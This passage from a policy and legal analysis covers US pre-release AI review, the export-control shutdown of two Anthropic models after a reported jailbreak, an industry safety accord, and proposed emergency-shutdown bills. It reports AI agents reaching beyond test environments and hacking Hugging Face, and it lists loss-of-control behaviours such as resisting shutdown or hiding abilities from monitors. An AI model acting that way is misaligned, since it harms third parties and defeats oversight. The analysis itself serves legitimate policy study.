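Their first job was to build a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Biden's reporting order had based its threshold on the amount of computation used in training, which a company can calculate in advance. Trump's test measures the danger more directly, but officials can apply it only once a model exists, and developers cannot check their own models against a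 classified threshold. The test also leaves out biological weapons and other risks unrelated to hacking.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners". These partners would get the model early to fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days run until the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, though many news reports described them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the public waits after that.

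An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump put off signing it in late May after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only the section itself, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law. The order gives nobody rights that a court could enforce, so if officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue under the order and could only stop cooperating.

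The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with it since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The order nevertheless put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge and required only that they consult the Commerce Department.

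### Could the president have made review compulsory?

A month before Trump signed the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Kicking the Tires* that they thought he probably could not force companies to hand over their models. They quickly dismissed two of the three statutes they examined, the emergency-powers act IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would be unlikely to stretch either law that far. They spent longer on the Defense Production Act, but read its information-gathering power as a way to find weak points in supply chains. They concluded that making a company hand over a model "does not fit neatly" into any part of that act.

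Ball and Frazier's argument is stronger on delaying a release than on getting access to a model. The Commerce Department had already used section 705 of the Act to demand test results, and the section also allows inspections. The government could therefore argue that testing a model on the developer's computers is an inspection, though it would still have to connect the test to the defence industry. But section 705 gives officials no power to hold back a release while they test, and a review that finishes after the release is much less useful. Ball and Frazier did not discuss export controls, which the government used in June to take two Anthropic models off the market.

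They preferred a voluntary period of two or three weeks in which CAISI would test a model before general release. If CAISI found a serious danger, CISA could draw on an existing federal fund to help hospitals, local governments and others protect their systems. They expected companies to agree, partly because no developer would want to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after skipping the test, and partly because cooperation might keep Congress or the president from imposing stricter requirements. The scheme would therefore rely to some extent on companies' fear of regulation.

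Congress could remove the legal doubt by passing a law. The Congressional Research Service suggested in July that legislators consider whether to require testing before release. It warned that the voluntary scheme would miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, if the definition was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find problems.

### The request to OpenAI

In late June, before the framework was in place, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*, citing Axios, attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and called it the US government's first attempt to limit a frontier model before its public release. Officials thought GPT-5.6 was about as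 good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos.

OpenAI agreed to limit the release. On 25 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). The company publicly confirmed the arrangement the next day, but in the same announcement it objected to making such a process "the long-term default", arguing that the limits deprive many people, including those who defend computer networks, of the best tools. GPT-5.6 became public on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

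The two offices had no obvious power to block the release, but the Commerce Department had just shown what it could do to Anthropic, and the White House didn't need to remind OpenAI of that. OpenAI also had its own reason to be careful, since it agreed that the model was comparable to Mythos, which Anthropic had chosen to keep from the public in April. OpenAI might have staged the release anyway, but its objection suggests that it would not have let officials pick the customers.

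The request also left companies unsure who was in charge, since it came from the White House while the controls on Anthropic came from the Commerce Department. Brad Carson, who heads Public First, a political group that supports AI safety, described the government's handling of Anthropic as an "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless approach". He accepted that the government should be able to recall a dangerous model, but wanted it to do so openly and fairly.

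### An unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August they went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

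Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly final models, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix what the testers find.

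The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. A developer can withdraw a closed model or change its safeguards after release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on a published test and an attacker could learn from it, but this doesn't explain why the definitions and the procedure should also be secret. Companies outside the meeting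 had to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read. Senate Democrats called the administration's handling of AI "unpredictable" the same day (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

It is also hard to tell how much the framework has changed what developers do, because the leading ones were already submitting models and the framework mostly put existing practice in writing. On 21 July, before officials had finished the framework, Google said it had given the government early access to the model 3.5 Flash Cyber.

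### The September accord

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed it with him. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

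The accord has four layers of control. The companies agreed on dates for them at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
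| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord does not create a government auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The June order offered the government a chance to examine the models, but none of the accord's four layers includes a report to the government.

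Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for standards across the industry. The accord's text reads, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

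Existing law might still give the promises some force. The FTC, for example, could treat a company's false claim to have an independent auditor as deceptive. Keeping the promises also carries legal risk, because the six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warned could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs had already sued over an alleged agreement among developers to slow down. Trump's signature on the accord probably does not by itself give the companies the antitrust defence in the Defense Production Act.

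### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

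The Force has 120 days to consult companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report is due in February 2027. Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

No statute gives the Force any authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. But its leaders, who include the chairman of the FTC and a senior Pentagon official, have plenty of authority in their own jobs. In mid-October the Force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Given those officials' powers, a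 company would be unwise to treat this as mere advice.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate criminal and civil AI cases and to serve as its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force also takes over the group that the department created in January to sue states over their AI laws.

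### Speed and consent

Supporters of voluntary arrangements can point out that such arrangements need no new law and that the leading companies have mostly welcomed them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the June order. A voluntary scheme can also become the basis for a binding one. Fifteen companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) described Biden's October 2023 executive order, which included compulsory reporting, as building on them.

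These arrangements varied in speed. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 within days of a private request, but the framework took two months and the accord gave companies three months to hire an auditor. The private request was the quickest and gave the company the fewest safeguards. OpenAI had no written order to challenge and no published standard to meet, and it could not know how long officials would take to approve its customers.

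Companies can also leave whenever they like, which matters most when cooperating would hurt their business. Waiting 13 days did OpenAI relatively little harm. A developer that would lose its lead over a competitor by waiting several months has much more reason to refuse, and neither the order nor the accord includes a penalty for refusing. Officials would then have to allow the release or use a power that binds the company, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June.

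## The export-control letter that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export-control letter saying that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company shut off both models worldwide that night, an outcome nobody could have forced under the voluntary scheme that President Trump had ordered ten days earlier. Lutnick withdrew the requirement after 18 days, and no court ruled on whether he had the power to impose it.

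### Three days on the market

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, runs alongside smaller AI systems called classifiers, which block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its cyber-defence programme.

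Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company warned at the launch that it could not rule out jailbreaks altogether.

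Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to make Fable 5 do some security work that its safeguards normally block. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. On Friday 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The two sides disagree about what happened that day. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", which it didn't explain (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). A senior White House official later called the controls "a last resort after begging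 them for hours", according to a Politico report cited by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By either account, Anthropic had about a day at most to answer the accusation.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence, "until further notice", to export either model to any country or to give any "foreign person" access to it anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reposted by News Times. Anthropic disabled both models before midnight.

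### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, set out the government's case in a post the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had got past Fable's safeguards, that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly". In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) quoted Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

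Anthropic said that Fable had found a few simple, known flaws. It later tested other models on the same material and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned this code. All eight models that Anthropic tested could write such code, including its small model Haiku 4.5.

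Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models it had compared, while the government published no evidence. Freifeld (2026) reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also supported Anthropic in an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic probably had the stronger case about how dangerous this particular jailbreak was.

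The government had a stronger argument about future risk. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. If Amazon could get past one safeguard within three days, a hostile government might get past more. Officials could not rule this out on a Friday afternoon.

The dispute also depends on which standard the government should apply. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguished a standard based on whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do from one based only on whether it has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's tests matter a great deal under the first standard but very little under the second. However, the government did not restrict GPT-5.5 and several other models, as it would have had to if it had applied the second standard consistently.

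This made some people suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Officials denied any connection, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Hegseth made the denial harder to believe by celebrating the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed the haste partly to clashing personalities. Hoefer also mentioned a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with the company.

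### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick's letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But Anthropic doesn't know the nationality of most of its users, and it would have committed an offence each time it gave access to someone the letter barred. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that people sign up with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location.

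Blocking access from foreign countries would not have been enough, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Giving access to a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco therefore counted as an export to Canada.

Anthropic could not check hundreds of millions of people in an evening, but R Street overstated the difficulty when it called compliance "completely impossible". With several weeks' notice, Anthropic could have checked the passports of business customers' employees, or reopened the models to organisations that had done so. The threat of criminal penalties is enough to explain the total shutdown, though Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggested that the shutdown might also have served a political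 purpose. Perhaps it did, since it gave American customers a reason to complain.

The letter also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models. Rozenshtein noted that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### What ended the controls

Lutnick explained in his letter how to apply for a licence but not what would persuade him to withdraw the requirement. One US official said that patching the jailbreak could settle the matter. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if Anthropic could not make the models jailbreak-proof, the outcome might depend on an "attitude fix". Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued for the next two weeks.

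On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the controls. Citing "significant progress", he let named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Fable 5 stayed offline. Although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, the government could check a short list of its users, which nobody could do for the general public.

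Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extremely strong.

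Anthropic also announced a set of commitments:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that are significantly more capable in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse to officials.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research with the government.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

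Lutnick never published his conditions, so it isn't clear how many of these promises he required. Anthropic had already been giving the government early access to models for nearly two years, and it might have offered some of the rest anyway. But it made the promises while the government was keeping its best product off the market, so they are hard to call voluntary. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The June executive order had said that its review scheme required no such approval.

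Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Under Anthropic's proposal, the score would depend on how much more the technique lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. No such scale existed on 12 June, and a future commerce secretary would not be required to use one.

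### The regulation and the statute

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies them as section 744.22(b) of the export regulations and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a provision of the 2018 export-control statute.

Under section 744.22, BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, or serve those agencies' purposes. The law firm Mayer Brown thought a model with Mythos's hacking abilities could plausibly pose such a risk. But Lutnick applied the requirement to every foreigner in the world, which the firm called unprecedented. This covered people with no obvious connection to Chinese military intelligence, such as a Canadian writing legal software.

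Chinese agents can open accounts from anywhere, so a rule limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. The government could make this argument, but agents can also pay an American to ask the questions for them. The same reasoning would therefore justify cutting off everyone, whereas the regulation is about particular military users and uses.

Section 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It has no list of countries, so it fits a worldwide restriction better, but the same section requires consultation and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The export statute's exemption from ordinary rulemaking would not clearly excuse him, because it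 does not cover steps that the statute itself requires. Lutnick could reasonably reply that an "interim" control is meant to come before that process, though this would let him restrict any new technology immediately by calling the control interim.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Even if both powers applied, Lutnick could use them only to control exports. The government therefore had to explain what Anthropic exports when Claude answers a foreigner's question. Rozenshtein considered three possibilities, some of which would justify much broader restrictions than others.

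| What Anthropic might be exporting | Which foreigners a licence requirement would reach |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly Anthropic employees who work with them |
| Answers containing controlled technical information | Users who receive such answers |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user |

The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and ordinary users never see them, so a control on weights could have justified only the part of the letter about Anthropic's own staff.

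Lutnick restricted access to the models. Giving access to a user inside the United States is a deemed export only if it "releases" technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cited a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release has to reveal the underlying technology, and that theoretical or potential access isn't enough. Someone chatting with Fable sees its answers but not its weights, architecture or code.

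For users abroad, the government would have to show that Anthropic sends the model to them. BIS had rejected similar reasoning for cloud computing. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that giving foreigners remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. BIS can change its position, but companies had built their businesses around this advice for years, and Lutnick did not explain why it no longer applied.

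The way the deemed-export rule treats ordinary software also weakens the government's case. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code. A Fable user gets less than someone who receives object code, because the user has no copy of the program.

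The government's best argument is that remote access allows distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this to Claude. If enough answers let a competitor copy much of what a model can do, remote access transfers something valuable. The objection is that reconstructing source code poses a similar risk, which the regulations allow. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so it is a better reason to limit suspicious accounts than to ban a foreigner from asking even one question.

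A second argument is that the models' answers are the exports. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. An answer explaining how to build one might therefore be controlled technology, and Anthropic clearly releases the answers to users. This argument avoids the problem with access, but most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with controlled items. Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. To defend a total ban, the government would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

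In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had urged Congress to pass. The bill would extend the export statute to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Critics of the letter reasonably ask why the House would pass such a bill if BIS already had the power. The vote is evidence of a gap in the statute but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass bills to settle a doubtful point, and one chamber's vote does not change the law. Even if the bill becomes law, BIS will have to show that a model is a controlled item before it can restrict remote use of it.

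Rozenshtein called the government's legal theory at least plausible on its face, unlike its attempt to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The theory does seem plausible for model weights and perhaps for some of the models' answers. A ban on all foreign access is much harder to defend, and the government would probably have lost on that point unless the judges had deferred heavily to it on national security.

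### The customer who sued

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers sued. Anthropic was negotiating with the officials who could lift the controls, and it publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had been using Fable 5 to build its product, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to have the directive set aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. It also planned to seek an order blocking enforcement while the case was pending.

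Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the export statute. It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the emergency-powers statute IEEPA protects. The second argument was weaker because Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA.

Legion could at least point to a concrete injury, but the government could end that injury by lifting the controls, and it did so a week after Legion sued. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that the company had voluntarily dropped its claims. The court never decided whether access to a model is an export.

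The dismissal did not prevent the government from doing the same to another company. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had given that risk to companies "like OpenAI" as one reason for suing, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

### Since June

By early December 2026, no second export-control letter against an AI model had become public. Such letters are normally confidential, so there may have been others. A developer might quietly comply with a letter about a few foreign customers, though a worldwide shutdown would be hard to hide.

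Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that BIS has often used these letters as a first step towards a public rule. It has not done so for AI models, and its November rule on chips did not replace the repealed control on model weights. That rule also gave BIS a new way to send letters, but only for chips and related items, according to WilmerHale.

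Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead add AI models to the control list under a temporary category for new technologies, with published technical limits. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence. Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set in law by Congress. Until Congress or BIS acts, a commerce secretary can send another letter to stop a model, and the developer will have to decide that evening whether to obey it.

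## American bills for emergency power over AI systems

Lutnick had to use an export regulation against Fable 5 because no statute tells officials when they may turn off an AI model. Three bills from the second half of 2026 would change that. Members of the U.S. House introduced two of them, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July. Both would create standby emergency powers. The third, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would immediately pause advanced AI development.

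### Writing the rules before the crisis

With a standby power, Congress settles most of the argument before an emergency starts by deciding which facts justify an order, who may issue it, how long it lasts and which court can review it. When something goes wrong, the official only has to check whether the facts meet those conditions, and can sign an order within hours. Companies also know beforehand what they might have to obey and how to appeal.

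Legislators have to define a crisis that hasn't happened yet. If they define it too narrowly, officials will go back to stretching old statutes, but if they define it too broadly, officials may use the power in ordinary disputes. Standby powers also tend to outlive the problems that led to them. Neither House bill has a sunset clause, so the new powers would last until Congress repealed them.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

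Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. For a risk to be catastrophic, there must be a foreseeable and material chance that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

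- help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that public sources could not;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The secretary would act in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this by explaining in writing why there is no time. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

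An order can cover a single use of a model or one group of users. It must also list the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must withdraw it once the company meets them. A secretary worried about Amazon's jailbreak could therefore have restricted the use of Fable for security work without taking the model away from everyone, and Anthropic would have known what to fix.

The company could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The department would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the secretary would choose the hearing officer. Ordinary court review, in the federal district court in Washington, would start only after a final order. Lutnick's controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. An order of that length under section 8 would have ended before a judge could consider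 whether the facts justified it.

In return, section 8 would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies could sue over restrictions imposed any other way. This seems aimed at episodes like the June letter, but an official could get around it by giving a different reason. Lutnick, for example, relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence, and a court would have had to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of his real motive.

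The exclusivity clause does not bind the states. The bill's separate limits on state AI laws target statutes such as California's frontier-safety law, SB 53, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Those limits don't mention emergency shutdown, so California could probably still give its own officials power to stop a model, though a developer would argue that a state order conflicted with the federal scheme.

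### Where the evidence would come from

Most facts about an unreleased model are known only inside the company that built it. The bill would give the Commerce Department some of these facts through reports and audits, with heavier duties for bigger developers.

Every developer above the bill's computation threshold would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Losing control of a model counts even if nobody is harmed. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a yearly outside audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the department.

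According to Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, an ordinary auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, while a licensed verifier judges whether the developer's safety practices are good enough. The verifier would report to the department and the developer at least every six months. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, who would then decide whether to issue an emergency order.

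Licensed verifiers would be a much better source of evidence than a rival's chief executive or a worried investor. But developers would choose their own verifiers, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of verifiers losing their licences.

The verification system would also start late. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department had licensed one that could take clients. Section 8 has no such delay, so for perhaps the first year and a half, the secretary could issue emergency orders without any verifier's reports to base them on.

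The department might also lack the staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates the under secretary who would run the system in one line of its definitions and provides no money except from developers' registration fees.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act because they worried that a company might be unable to stop its own AI system. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering others AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within the Homeland Security Department, would write the detailed rules and update who is covered, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under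 new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off all users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down completely. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or switching customers to an earlier version. Milder steps matter because a hospital or power company might depend on the model the government wants to stop.

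The homeland security secretary could order any of these actions after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the response would have to be proportionate. Covered incidents include a system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

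After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which officials then check. Separately, companies must report covered incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, compared with three days under the FRONTIER Act. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million a day.

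Orders under this bill have no expiry date, and the secretary has no duty to withdraw one when the danger passes. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request is treated as denied if the secretary doesn't reply within five days. The company can go to the D.C. Circuit at once, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would have to wait for a second order. But the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule, and the same court took almost seven months to rule on Anthropic's blacklisting.

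### A pause without a trigger

Sanders and Casar think waiting for an emergency is the wrong approach. Their bill would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the agency would then monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The Associated Press reported in *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill.

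No official would have to prove that a particular model was dangerous, so the halt would not depend on discovering the danger in time. But developers of harmless systems would also have to stop until Congress and the president set up an agency.

The definition of superintelligence is also broad. It covers a system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some existing models might meet the first test on a literal reading, although most people use "superintelligence" to mean something far beyond human ability.

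| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already happened | None; the pause and the ban apply from the start |
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, through CISA | Congress, then a new agency |
| Evidence needed | A preliminary determination, then a written finding for a final order | A determination that the incident occurred | None for the pause |
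| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | None | The pause lasts until the agency's rules and reviews are ready; the ban is permanent |
| Court review | District court in Washington, normally only after a final order | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | None described in the sponsors' summary |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day; for wilful violations, a $1 million fine and ten years in prison | $20 million a day for defying an order | "Corporate death penalty", presumably dissolution; 20 years in prison for individuals |

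### Applying the triggers to the Hugging Face attack

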